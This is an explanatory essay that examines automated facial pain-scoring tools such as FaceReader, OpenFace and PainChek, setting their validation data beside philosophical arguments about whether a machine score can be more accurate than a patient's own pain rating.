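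| Movement | Clips in which coders saw it | Clips in which FaceReader saw it | Share of the coders' cases that FaceReader found | Share of FaceReader's cases that the coders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowering (AU4) | 393 | 300 | 63% | 67% |
| Cheek raising (AU6) | 174 | 31 | 15% | 67% |
| Lid tightening (AU7) | 252 | 154 | 36% | 44% |
| Nose wrinkling (AU9) | 74 | 44 | 32% | 45% |
| Upper lip raising (AU10) | 151 | 40 | 27% | 54% |
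| Eyes closed (AU43) | 56 | 136 | 71% | 19% |
| Lips parted (AU25) | 195 | 99 | 46% | 74% |
| Jaw dropped (AU26) | 161 | 50 | 27% | 73% |

Across the 20 action units that FaceReader can detect, it found 36% of the instances the coders found, and the coders confirmed 43% of the instances it found. The average F1 was 0.32. FaceReader missed nearly two-thirds of lid tightening, which is part of the most common movement in pain. When a patient lowers the brows, tightens the lids and raises the upper lip, FaceReader would detect all three movements only about 6% of the time if its misses were independent (0.63 × 0.36 × 0.27). The misses probably cluster in faint expressions, so the true figure would be higher, but many PSPI scores would still be too low.

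FaceReader made the opposite error with closed eyes, finding more cases than the human coders did. The coders counted only closures longer than half a second, so the extra cases may be blinks. An extra point for a blink matters little in a PSPI of 10, but it can turn a score of 0 into a sign of pain.

The test favored the software in some ways. The researchers excluded 44 of the original 126 people because their faces did not respond consistently to pain, as well as people whose glasses or hair covered part of the face. They also checked only whether a movement occurred in a clip, not its strength or exact timing, both of which are needed for the PSPI. Earlier tests of FaceReader found agreement of around 70%, but they used young actors posing emotions in good light. Tests of other programs on real pain, including OpenFace in older adults, were about as disappointing as the 2022 results.

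Some newer work tests which measurements best predict pain, rather than whether software codes faces as a person would. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, a 2026 review, describes a study of patients after surgery in which chin raising (AU17) and lip stretching (AU20), neither of which is in the PSPI, accompanied severe pain. The position of the head and of points on the face predicted severe pain better than action units did, ranking pairs of patients correctly 85% to 96% of the time. Using these positions avoids errors in coding action units, but head position may also depend on how staff arranged the pillows, so a model that relies on it would need testing on another ward.

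### PSPI and self-report in a pain clinic

Bi and colleagues compared the PSPI with patients' own pain ratings in ordinary care. Their SMP dataset covers people with sympathetically mediated pain, a form of chronic pain that involves the nerves controlling sweating and blood flow. They filmed 36 patients with a smartphone before and shortly after pain-relieving injections, at an initial and a final visit. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 immediately after each recording. Some patients missed recordings, so there were 72 videos.

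The team used OpenFace to estimate the action units in each frame and calculated a PSPI from them. OpenFace does not measure closed eyes, so they used its blink signal instead. They then averaged the PSPI over each video and compared the average with the patient's rating.

The correlation was about −0.07, so patients who reported more pain did not tend to have higher facial scores. The share of frames with a high PSPI was also nearly uncorrelated with reported pain, at about 0.03. With 72 videos, the true correlation for the facial scores could plausibly lie between about −0.30 and 0.16, and the range is somewhat wider because many patients appear more than once. It still excludes the correlation of 0.36 from the study of shoulder patients.

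The result does not prove that a human coder's PSPI would fail equally badly. OpenFace makes many errors on real faces, and Bi and colleagues found that some patients had a high PSPI because talking moved their brows and eyelids. The patients also had chronic pain and were not moving a sore joint, so they had less reason to grimace. But in a clinic that installed such software, it would make the same errors, and the patients would also talk and have chronic pain.

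After this comparison, the researchers removed eight recordings in which the PSPI and the patient's rating were in extreme disagreement, and ran their main experiments on the remaining 64, as the paper's appendix reports. The exclusion doesn't change the −0.07, which covers all 72 recordings, but it does affect how to interpret the software's accuracy.

Removing cases in which two measures disagree can make unrelated measures look correlated. Suppose two unrelated measures both follow bell curves. If researchers drop the 8 cases out of 72 in which the measures differ most, the correlation among the rest will be about 0.25 on average. That is as large as the average link between pain behaviour and ratings that Labus and colleagues found across 29 studies. Bi and colleagues' rule was not identical, so the size of the effect in their data may differ.

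The exclusion is also hard to square with the paper's own conclusion that the PSPI is not a reliable substitute for self-report in this clinic. If so, a mismatch between the PSPI and a patient's rating is little reason to think the recording is faulty. A video full of talking may be worth removing, and researchers could identify it without looking at the patient's rating. But pain software needs to detect patients who have a still face and a rating of 9.

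Even on the 64 easier videos, the software did little better than making the same guess for every video. The table shows how many videos the best program classified correctly when the team grouped ratings into three, four or five levels.

| Levels | Best program | Always choosing the most common level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 of 64 (47%) | 28 of 64 (44%) |
| 4 | 24 of 64 (38%) | 23 of 64 (36%) |
| 5 | 19 of 64 (30%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |

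When pain was divided into three or four levels, a simple program that used action units and the PSPI did best by this measure. Bi and colleagues' new network had higher accuracy than that program when averaged over patients. With five levels it reached 25.5%, but the margin of error was about 6 points, a range that includes the 20% expected from guessing. They describe its performance as modest.

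The eight missing videos leave the five-level result uncertain. The best program's accuracy would be 26% (19 of 72 videos) if it had misclassified all eight, and 38% if it had classified them all correctly. The lower end is more likely, because a program that learns from faces will probably do worst where the face and the rating disagree. A hospital could not apply the same exclusion to patients who cannot speak, because the exclusion depends on the rating that the software is meant to replace.

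## What "objective" can mean for a pain score

In Scientific American's *The Problem with Pain Scores*, a pain physician complains that "seven out of 10" is a number but not an objective, replicable measure of pain. A machine score is easier to replicate, but people use "objective" in at least three senses, and a score can be objective in two of them and still measure the patient's pain inaccurately.

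### Agreement, independence and truth

In one sense, a pain score is objective if different people who use the same method on the same patient get the same result. Two nurses who run the same program on the same recording will normally get the same score, but two nurses who use an observational scale may not. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a stricter test in which results must be consistent across different instruments, environments and models, so agreement between two copies of one program is not enough to pass.

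"Objective" can also mean independent of the patient's own report. Software that uses only a camera is independent in this sense at the bedside, but it may still depend on other patients' reports if developers trained it on their pain ratings. PainChek relies on a carer's observations instead of the patient's report.

The remaining sense is truth, which means that the score is right about the pain the patient feels. Suppose that staff point a camera at a paralysed patient in intensive care who is awake and in severe pain. Every nurse would get a PSPI close to 0 without asking the patient anything, so the score would have complete agreement and independence but would be wrong about the patient's pain.

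The *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes a reading, which describes the instrument, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the thing measured. Getting from a reading to an outcome takes assumptions. Going from "PSPI 0" to "this patient has no pain" assumes that pain would have moved the patient's face. Agreement and independence mostly concern the reading, so neither can justify that assumption.

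### Casser's argument

The philosopher Laurenz Casser argues that pain devices cannot claim more authority than patients' ratings. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain is an experience, and only the person who has it can observe it directly.
2. Developers who want to know whether a device tracks pain must therefore check it against what people say about their pain.
3. A device cannot be more trustworthy than the ratings that show it works.
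4. So when a device and a patient's rating disagree, the device has no authority to overrule the rating.

A developer might try to avoid step 2 by checking the device against the strength of the stimulus. Researchers once studied pain in much this way. Djordjevic (2023), in *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?*, describes a law they used:

S = k × Iᵃ

Here S is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, k is a constant and a depends on the kind of stimulus. The formula doesn't include anyone's rating. Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, rejected this approach after seeing soldiers in the Second World War who had severe wounds but reported no pain. He also found that the effect of painkillers changed with what the researchers knew about the injection. Beecher then introduced what Djordjevic believes was the first scale on which patients scored their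 own pain. Heat settings are still used as training labels, but they are evidence about pain only because people say that hotter probes hurt more, so step 2 holds for them too.

Step 3 is easier to dispute. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, answers a similar argument by the researcher Morten Overgaard and calls the supposed limit on accuracy the "Ceiling Problem". Pauen argues that if the limit were real, thermometers could never have become more accurate than human skin, because people first checked them against their sense of touch.

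### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The simplest reply to Casser is that a device can learn from many ratings at once. Suppose five patients make the same facial expression and all have pain of exactly 6, but use the scale differently and answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A program trained only on their answers would give this expression the average, 6. That score would be right for all five patients, while their own ratings would be off by 1.2 points on average. The program would be more accurate than the ratings it was trained on, so step 3 is not true in general.

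The reply holds only if the differences between the ratings are errors, and those errors are independent. If the five patients' pain really was 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their ratings would all be right and the program would be wrong by 1.2 points on average. The training data would be the same whether the patients' pain differed or only their ratings did. Asking each patient several times would help identify careless answers, but not a fixed habit of rating high or low. Such habits are likely, because the top of the scale is usually "the worst pain imaginable" and, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), people usually rate pain by reference to their earlier experiences.

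A more serious problem arises when the same people under-report their pain and also show less of it. In this invented example, open patients say and show what they feel, while reserved patients hold back both their words and their faces:

| Patients | Actual pain | Average rating | Facial expression | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, mild pain | 3 | 3 | Slight | 3 |
| Open, severe pain | 8 | 8 | Strong | 8 |
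| Reserved, severe pain | 8 | 3 | Slight | 3 |

The program's scores match the average ratings perfectly, so a validation study would show no error, even though the program underestimates every reserved patient's pain by 5 points. More data would not help, because each new reserved patient would add another slight expression rated 3. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that, in general, a bias common to all the measurements does not cancel when researchers average them.

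The result changes if reserved patients understate their pain in words but not in their faces. Suppose that nine open patients and one reserved patient all have pain of 8 and grimace strongly. The nine rate their pain 8 and the reserved patient rates it 3, so the program learns a score of 7.5 for that face. Its score for the reserved patient is off by half a point, while the patient's own rating is off by 5.

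Whether a facial score can be more accurate than a patient's own rating depends on whether the two share the same errors. Some evidence suggests that they do. Kleck's volunteers showed and reported less pain when someone was watching, although they may also have felt less. In the alcohol experiment, however, faces became more active while ratings stayed the same. Nobody has measured how often patients hide pain in both their faces and their ratings, and doing so would be difficult because the two measures that researchers would normally compare would agree.

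### Checking a device against something else

Pauen's stronger reply is that researchers can use a third source of evidence. In one experiment, volunteers saw a different moving pattern with each eye, which makes people see one pattern at a time, switching back and forth. Researchers compared the volunteers' reports of the switches with their eye movements, which follow whichever pattern they are seeing. To find out which was more accurate, they ran a version in which they changed the picture themselves and so knew when each switch happened. The eye movements matched the actual switches more accurately than the reports did.

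Pauen applies the idea to pain with a thought experiment. Researchers apply heat at six temperatures to a group of people, who report their pain only as weak, medium or strong. A brain classifier's output rises one level with each temperature, and the group's average report also rises at every step. Pauen concludes that the classifier would then be distinguishing six levels of felt pain, more than any one person's report can.

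This is a good argument that a device could in principle detect finer differences in pain than the ratings do. But an experimenter who changes a picture knows almost exactly what the volunteer then sees, while one who turns up a heat probe knows the temperature but not how much pain the volunteer feels. If a volunteer feels no difference between two temperatures, a classifier that distinguishes them might be tracking nociception instead of pain. The group's average shows that the extra heat hurts some people more, but not that it hurts everyone more.

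Pauen also cites a 2016 experiment by Ma and colleagues with citalopram, an antidepressant that can relieve pain. Pain ratings and the Neurologic Pain Signature both fell after the drug, but only the fall in the signature was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the signature is more sensitive to pain than the ratings are. A significant result and a non-significant one may differ very little, and a drug that acts on the brain might change a brain scan without changing the pain as much. Pauen offers the case only as a proof of principle.

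For the face, researchers would need a change in pain whose size they know without asking the patient, like the experimenter's switching of the picture. An effective nerve block comes close, because they have good reason to expect pain in the blocked area to fall. It could confirm that a score falls when pain does, but not that the score is right when it falls and the patient says the block failed.

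### How thermometers came to correct the hand

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, describes how scientists solved a similar circularity problem in measuring temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted early instruments, called thermoscopes, because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and later added numbers by marking fixed points such as freezing and boiling water. Eventually they could use the instruments to correct their sense of touch. For example, if you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope will show that it has one temperature.

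Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may depart from it. Repeating this process, so that each stage corrects the one before, is what Chang calls epistemic iteration.

Scientists could not choose between thermometers just by checking which agreed with touch. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C. To infer temperature from the height of the liquid, they had to know how that height depends on temperature, but they could not check this without already knowing the temperature. Anyone who infers pain from facial movement has the same problem.

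In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a method that needed little theory to choose between types of thermometer. He tested how well thermometers of the same type agreed when he varied how they were made. According to NYU, two mercury thermometers made with different glass differed by 6.5 degrees at 350°C, while two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault chose air thermometers. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this kind of consistency as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity, but not a final proof.

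Pain scores have not reached Regnault's stage. The equivalent test would be to score the same patients with programs that different teams had built using different methods, and see whether the scores agreed. The evidence so far is discouraging, since programs often lose much of their accuracy on a new dataset, and FaceReader and human coders disagreed about which movements were present. Even good agreement would establish little by itself, because all the programs would be scoring the same face, and if the patient was reserved, all the scores would be too low.

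Pain also lacks fixed points for calibrating a scale, because no event produces the same pain in everybody. The boiling point of water varied by more than a degree between glass and metal vessels, but scientists could find the causes and control them. Two people who disagree about the warmth of a bowl of water can both put their hands in it and discover that the difference lies in their hands, but they cannot both feel one patient's pain.

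Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that smell tests count as real measurement and improve through the same repeated correction as physical measurement does. But a smell test can have right answers because the examiner knows what is in the bottle.

In IASP's *Is an objective brain measure of pain possible?*, the pain researcher Stuart Derbyshire points to another limit of the thermometer comparison. A normal thermometer reading is a good reason to say that a patient has no fever, but not that the patient does not feel feverish. Similarly, a normal brain scan could show that the expected brain response is absent, but not that the patient feels no pain. Thermometers replaced touch because scientists wanted to know the temperature of the water, whereas clinicians treating pain want to know about the feeling itself.

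### Whether pain is private

In *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, Djordjevic and Saab (2024) accept that pain is subjective, in the sense that it exists only if someone experiences it. They reject the further claim that pain is private, meaning that only the sufferer can know whether there is pain and what it is like. This claim may seem to follow if only the patient can observe the pain. They find it in Margo McCaffery's well-known nursing definition of pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is".

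Djordjevic and Saab's main argument is that if pain were completely private, nobody could understand anyone else's pain. Someone who saw a child crying could not conclude that the child felt something similar to their own pain, because judging similarity requires access to both. They conclude that the link between pain and its expression is not accidental, since people do recognise pain in others, and babies and adults in pain urgently seek help. They compare pain with depression, which is also subjective. A psychiatrist looks for signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep, and can correct a patient who sincerely but wrongly believes they are depressed.

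They are just as critical of the idea of a "pain meter", which assumes that a person is in pain if and only if certain biological markers are present. A test tube containing the right chemicals would be in pain by that definition. A patient could receive drugs for pain they did not feel, and another could be judged pain-free while in agony. They propose that clinicians treat the patient's own account as the ground truth and supplement it with physiological measurements. For example, a test can show that an opioid has reached its receptors, but only the patient can confirm that the pain has eased.

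If pain is like depression, assessment should start from the patient's account, but that account shouldn't always be decisive. Yet Djordjevic and Saab also write that the patient's narrative always settles how the pain is. They reply in effect that the patient is the best-placed expert, since how a sensation feels depends on that person's history and expectations. That is a good reason to give the patient's account great weight, but it doesn't show that the account can never be mistaken.

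Derbyshire, in *Pain and the dangers of objectivity*, also denies that pain is private. Derbyshire argues that pain is rooted in a "socially negotiated subjectivity", and that brain measures cannot even in principle replace subjective ones, because they record physical changes and lose the social part. So denying that pain is private does not lead these writers to favor machine scores. Their view does favor the face over a brain scan, because a grimace is one way people make pain known to each other. But people interpret a grimace by knowing who is making it and what has just happened, and a program that analyzes only the face lacks that information.

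### An exchange in *Nature Neuroscience*

In June 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* published two short articles on these questions. They concern biological markers of pain, such as brain scans, but their arguments apply to any measure that might compete with a patient's report. In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) accept that brain imaging is important for understanding how pain works, but hold that "the gold standard of measuring pain will always be the self-report".

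Choong-Wan Woo, who worked on the personal brain models of people with fibromyalgia, agrees in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age* (2026) that no biological test can prove or disprove another person's pain. But he argues that an incomplete marker can still add something, because all evidence about pain, including what the patient says, is imperfect. In a drug trial, for instance, patients' expectations affect their ratings, and a biological measure might help separate the effect of the drug from the effect of those expectations. Woo regards how much a marker adds, and in which settings, as an empirical question.

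Some arithmetic shows how much the answer could vary. Suppose that a facial score has a correlation of 0.3 with pain, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in pain researchers could explain in two imaginary groups:

| Group | Correlation of rating with pain | Explained by rating alone | Explained by rating and face |
|---|---|---|---|
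| Patients who use the scale well | 0.8 | 64% | 65% |
| Patients whose ratings are unreliable | 0.3 | 9% | 17% |

In the group that uses the scale well, ratings and facial scores would have a correlation of 0.24, close to the 0.25 that Labus and colleagues found. Adding the facial score to the rating would explain about one more percentage point of the variance in pain. In the other group, which might include people with moderate dementia, adding it would nearly double the variance explained by the rating alone. If ratings and facial scores shared errors, the gain would be different and could disappear.

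Woo is right that an imperfect marker can add information, and Vollert and colleagues are right about patients who can describe their pain well. Their "always" is harder to defend, because it rules out the gradual correction that Chang describes. But nobody has yet found a marker that could start that correction.

### When the patient says 8 and the machine says 1

Suppose that a patient rates their pain at 8 and the software gives a score of 1 on the same scale. The nurse needs to know how much the low score should reduce confidence in the patient's answer. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

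odds after = odds before × (chance of a low score if the pain is severe ÷ chance of a low score if it is not)

If a nurse is 95% sure that a patient who says 8 has severe pain, the odds are 19 to 1. In the brain-scanning study with two-minute periods of heat, volunteers in severe pain showed it in their faces only 30% of the time. A camera that caught one random moment would have given them a low score 70% of the time. If 90% of people without severe pain also get a low score, this result changes the odds to 19 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 14.8 to 1, and the nurse should now be 94% sure. Filming for longer would make a low score somewhat more informative, but patients in general probably show severe pain less than 30% of the time, which would make it less informative.

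Self-reports can be wrong, though. *What's the score in pain assessment?* (von Baeyer, 2012) describes a six-year-old who is sweating, rigid and groaning a few hours after a major operation, with a pained expression, but who rates the pain as 0. The anaesthetic should have worn off, and nobody has given any other pain relief. The child may misunderstand the scale, hope to go home sooner, want to spare their parents worry or be afraid of another needle. Von Baeyer concludes that self-report is the primary source of information about pain, but not a gold standard that always overrides other evidence.

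Pauen's account of conflicts explains why the two cases differ. On this account, anyone who rejects a report should have several sources of evidence and, ideally, an explanation of why the person got it wrong. In Anton's syndrome, people with damage to the brain's visual areas are blind but insist that they can see. Doctors do not believe them because several kinds of evidence support one another. The patients fail simple tests, such as noticing which hand the doctor holds out, and their descriptions are generic. Scans show the brain damage, which also helps to explain why they make such claims.

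The case of the six-year-old meets that standard. The child has had an operation, shows several kinds of pain behaviour and could have any of several plausible reasons for saying 0. For the patient who says 8, the only contrary evidence is a still face, and the report could still be true because many people in severe pain show little. A sensible nurse would believe the patient, look for the cause of the pain and treat the score of 1 as a probable miss. If there were other reasons for doubt, such as the patient seeming confused about which end of the scale was which, the nurse could ask again in words.

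Averaging the two numbers would be a mistake, because the result, 4.5, matches neither the patient's account nor the face. According to von Baeyer, there is no logical way to merge estimates from different sources into one true score, but clinicians often change patients' ratings when they write them down, partly because charts have space for only one number. In principle, a statistician could weight the two sources, as in the table above, but only by knowing how closely each follows pain. Charting the rating and the machine score separately would at least preserve the disagreement.

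### Whose word counts for less

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. *Inaudible and invisible* (Bornemann-Cimenti, 2026) reviews how philosophers have applied the idea to pain. People with chronic pain often meet disbelief at one clinic after another, and studies have found prejudiced differences by race and sex in pain assessment and treatment. Some patients learn to say less about their pain because they expect doubt, and a clinician who reads their silence as comfort makes the problem worse.

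Machine scores could give clinicians a new reason to disbelieve patients. Naeem (2025), in *AI and the Complexity of Pain*, argues that automated pain detection uses few indicators and insufficiently diverse training data, and so could add to the harm already done to people in pain, especially in marginalised groups. Loh, Romele and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Pain Recognition for Non-clinical Applications*, examine epistemic injustice, the broader term for wronging people as knowers, in uses outside the clinic. In those settings, there may be nobody with medical training to question the score. Patients may also come to doubt themselves if a machine repeatedly rates their pain as slight.

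A nurse who believes the software over every patient is not prejudiced, so this would not be testimonial injustice on Fricker's strict definition. It could have the same effect if the software makes more errors for some groups. Men's faces moved less than women's in the heat experiments, for example, so trusting the score equally for everyone would lead staff to doubt more men. Some philosophers think Fricker's idea is too narrow, and one proposal is that clinicians also wrong patients when they don't bother to ask further questions, even if they believe what they hear. A quick score from a camera makes it easier not to ask. Other critics doubt that the literature on epistemic injustice in medicine is coherent or has good evidence behind it, but the practical danger to patients is the same whether or not it is called epistemic injustice.

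Naeem recommends diverse datasets, explainable algorithms, transparency about both, and systems that developers can keep improving. These measures would help with differences between groups, but they would do less for reserved patients. Every group includes such patients, and even a perfectly fair program would score their faces as pain-free.

Woo replies that many people with chronic pain suffer because nobody can see their pain, not because anybody measures it too much. Others already doubt their reports, so further evidence might support them. Woo cites research in which many such people were open to new diagnostic tests or wanted them. Woo thinks the outcome depends on how clinics, courts and society use the technology.

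This is a serious reply, but it works only for patients who get a high score. Suppose doctors doubt 100 patients who are all in severe pain, and software gives 40 of them a high score. If the doctors count a high score as support and ignore a low one, 40 patients gain and nobody loses. If they also count a low score as evidence against the patient, the other 60 are worse off. Woo most wants to help people with chronic pain, but in Bi and colleagues' pain clinic the facial scores had almost no correlation with patients' ratings, so for these patients even the high scores would be close to random.

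A rule that lets a score raise concern but never lower it would prevent much of the harm, though it would be hard to follow. Once doctors are used to seeing high scores from patients in pain, they may start to doubt that patients without high scores are in pain.

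## Validity for clinical use

A pain score helps a patient only if the software measures the facial expression correctly, the measurement indicates pain in that kind of patient, the final score is repeatable and accurate, and somebody acts on it in a way that helps. Losses at each step compound. If 100 residents are in pain, the software detects 70 of them, staff respond to 60% of the alerts and half of the treatments work, only 21 residents get relief.

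PainChek is a good product to test in this way, because researchers in several countries have studied it and US regulators have reviewed it.

### How PainChek reaches a score

To use PainChek, a carer points a phone or tablet at the patient's face for three seconds while the software checks for nine facial actions. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions. Each facial action and each "yes" adds 1 point, for a total of 0 to 42. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) lists all 42 items.

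| Domain | Scored by | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Software | 9 | Lowered brows, tightened eyelids, stretched mouth |
| Voice | Carer | 9 | Groaning, crying, sighing |
| Movement | Carer | 7 | Restlessness, guarding part of the body, pacing |
| Behaviour | Carer | 7 | Aggression, confusion, distress |
| Activity | Carer | 4 | Resisting care, altered sleep |
| Body | Carer | 6 | Sweating, rapid breathing, painful medical conditions |

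A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain. The developers set these cut-offs by calibrating the score against the Abbey Pain Scale.

The camera supplies at most 9 of the 42 possible points, or 21%. If the software found all nine facial actions and the carer answered "no" to everything, the patient would score 9, which is rated as mild pain. A patient with a still face could score 33, which is far into the severe range. The face matters most when the checklist total is near a cut-off. A patient with 7 points from the carer would be rated as having mild pain if the face were still and severe pain if it showed all nine actions.

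A person can easily score some points without being in pain. The nine facial actions include raised cheeks, pulled-up lip corners and parted lips, so a broad smile could add 3 points. A woman with dementia and arthritis who is confused and restless, wanders, sleeps badly, resists washing and has abandoned her usual routine could get 7 points from the checklist, enough to count as mild pain even if nothing hurt at that moment. The app's definitions of each item may stop some carers from ticking long-standing habits.

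### Whether the software reads the face correctly

The best check would be to have trained FACS coders score the same videos as the app. Pu, Coppieters and colleagues used a less direct one in *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain in residents with dementia*. They analysed 1,820 PainChek assessments that carers made of 46 residents with dementia and chronic pain, before and after sessions with a social robot. They then tested which of the nine facial actions were associated with a higher adjusted PainChek score.

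Six facial movements were significantly linked to pain. A horizontally stretched mouth had the strongest link, followed by lowered brows, parted lips, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and closed eyes. Raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and pulled-up lip corners had no significant link. The result for lip corners is unsurprising because people also pull them up when they smile, but tightening around the eyes was the most common movement in the studies of heat pain and sore shoulders. The software may miss it among wrinkles, or residents may narrow their eyes for many other reasons. Human coding of the same faces could help distinguish between these explanations, and Pu and colleagues want human observers to validate the facial analysis before anyone uses it for clinical decisions.

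A much larger study, *Digital decoding of the multidimensional pain experience* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026), also linked a stretched mouth to higher scores. It covered 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The odds of higher pain were 4.6 times as high when the software detected a stretched mouth, and 27.9 times as high when the carer ticked "distressed". PainChek Ltd funded the study.

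These odds ratios are partly circular, because each item adds a point to the total that defines the pain level. If the 42 items were unrelated to each other and to pain, and each was present 10% of the time, any one item would still multiply the odds of scoring 7 or more by about 2.3, and the odds of scoring 12 or more by about 3.7. The sample of two million assessments makes the ratios more precise but does not remove this problem.

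The timing of a face scan can also cause errors. In the brain-scanning study with two-minute periods of heat, volunteers in severe pain grimaced for 142 of 480 seconds, in about 28 bursts of five seconds. A three-second face scan at a random moment would overlap a grimace at most 47% of the time ((142 + 28 × 3) ÷ 480). Carers can improve the odds by scanning just after they move the patient, when pain is more likely to show.

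### Whether the score indicates pain

PainChek is meant for residents who cannot say how much pain they are in, so researchers have compared it with other observational scales. Sampson and colleagues did this with 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. PainChek's correlation with the PAINAD checklist was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement, and with the Abbey scale it was 0.76 at rest.

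The researchers also used a scale of general physical discomfort, which covers problems such as shortness of breath. At rest, PainChek scores had a correlation of −0.56 with this scale, which is negative because high scores on the scale mean comfort. PainChek therefore tracked general discomfort about as closely as it tracked pain as measured by PAINAD. Sampson and colleagues suggest that the app may help to distinguish pain from other discomfort, because scores rose after movement. But being moved can also frighten or tire a patient, so a rise in scores does not separate pain from other distress.

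The three pain scales also disagreed about how many patients were in pain at all:

| Scale | Share with pain at rest | Share with pain after movement |
|---|---|---|
| PAINAD | 40% | 51% |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 43% | Not measured |
| PainChek | 14% | 33% |

Two pain scales can correlate highly even if one identifies far fewer patients as being in pain, because their scores can rise and fall together while one stays below its cut-off. When patients were at rest, the PainChek and Abbey categories matched 60% of the time, which the researchers call substantial agreement. An app that reported "no pain" for every patient would have matched the Abbey scale 57% of the time. We do not know which scale was right, but staff who replaced PAINAD with PainChek would identify far fewer patients to treat.

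Carers' biases can also affect the checklist scores. Brett and Severn's 2023 Canadian review of the technology describes a study of care homes in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total PainChek scores than other residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the facial part. Carers may have overlooked signs of pain in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents, or lacked training in how those residents express it. This supports automating the facial assessment, although a nine-point facial score may also be too coarse to show a modest difference.

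A second study of the same two million assessments, *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how much pain and distress overlap in the score. The researchers counted 11 checklist items that make residents harder to care for, such as aggression, screaming and resisting care. Residents with severe pain had an average of 5.3 of these items, and those with no pain had 0.6. The researchers conclude that pain adds to carers' burden, but acknowledge that the items are part of the pain score, which may inflate the link. They also had no information about other illnesses, such as a urinary infection that might cause confusion. PainChek Ltd supplied the data, and two of the four researchers, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeffery Hughes, have worked for the company.

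### The US trial

The trial behind the US decision took place in five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a company support page, gives the fullest account. The residents had moderate to severe dementia, and their carers judged that they could not reliably report pain. Once a week, for up to ten sessions, one rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale on the same resident, both at rest and after movement. Neither rater knew the other's result. The analysis covered 103 of the 104 people enrolled.

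The researchers excluded anyone who was partly or completely unable to show facial expressions, for example because of facial palsy. This is reasonable for a first test of facial software, but the results do not show how well the software works for people with weak or masked faces, who are common in nursing homes.

Burack, Mak and colleagues (2025) report in *It only hurts when I move* that 95% of the residents had chronic pain and 85% took pain medication. The average PainChek score was 5.8 at rest and 8.2 after movement, so a typical resident went from "no pain" to "mild pain" when walked or repositioned.

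The main test was how often PainChek gave the same category as the Abbey scale. Conversely, the last column gives the share of PainChek results in each category that the Abbey scale matched. Those figures come from *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), two of whose five authors worked for PainChek.

| Category | Abbey results that PainChek matched (95% interval) | Target | Outcome | PainChek results that Abbey matched |
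|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% (88.7–96.8%) | Lower limit above 85% | Met | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1%) | Lower limit above 73% | Missed | 89.0% |
| Moderate | 75.0% (65.4–86.8%) | Estimate above 73% | Met | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100%) | Estimate above 73% | Met | 38.3% |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet because only the estimate had to exceed 73%, whereas for mild pain the lower limit of the interval had to. If the researchers had applied the stricter rule throughout, PainChek would have missed all three targets for people in pain. They used the looser rule because few residents had moderate or severe pain, but having few cases also makes the result less certain.

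The "no pain" row matters most for safety. PainChek found no pain in nearly all the assessments that the Abbey scale rated pain-free, but the Abbey scale indicated pain in about a quarter of the assessments that PainChek rated "no pain". Together with the London figures, this suggests that PainChek tends to miss mild pain. The Abbey scale confirmed only 38% of PainChek's "severe" results. Both figures for severe pain would fit, for example, a trial in which the Abbey scale found 6 severe cases and PainChek found 13, with 5 in common. According to PainChek, the small number of severe cases leaves its accuracy for severe pain uncertain.

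### Repeatability

In the retest analysis, PainChek had an ICC of 0.73 and the Abbey scale 0.59. The uncertainty ranges overlapped (0.62 to 0.81 and 0.44 to 0.71), so PainChek's advantage is likely but not certain. A score can also be stable because it includes items such as "painful medical conditions" and "confused", which will often get the same answer every time. These items raise the ICC without helping the nurse judge the patient's pain that day.

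PainChek gave the same category on both occasions in 66.7% of cases. It repeated its first result for 82% of the residents it had first placed in the "no pain" category, 56% of those in mild, 53% in moderate and 25% in severe. Residents' pain may have changed between the two assessments, which would make either tool look less repeatable than it is.

The ICC also allows a rough estimate of how far a score must move before a nurse can be confident that something has changed:

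smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − ICC)

After movement, PainChek scores varied between assessments with a standard deviation (SD) of 3.92, so the smallest reliable change is about 5.6 points. A rise from 8 to 12 would move a resident from mild to moderate pain, but it could easily be noise. The moderate band is only 4 points wide, so a single score cannot place a resident in it with much confidence.

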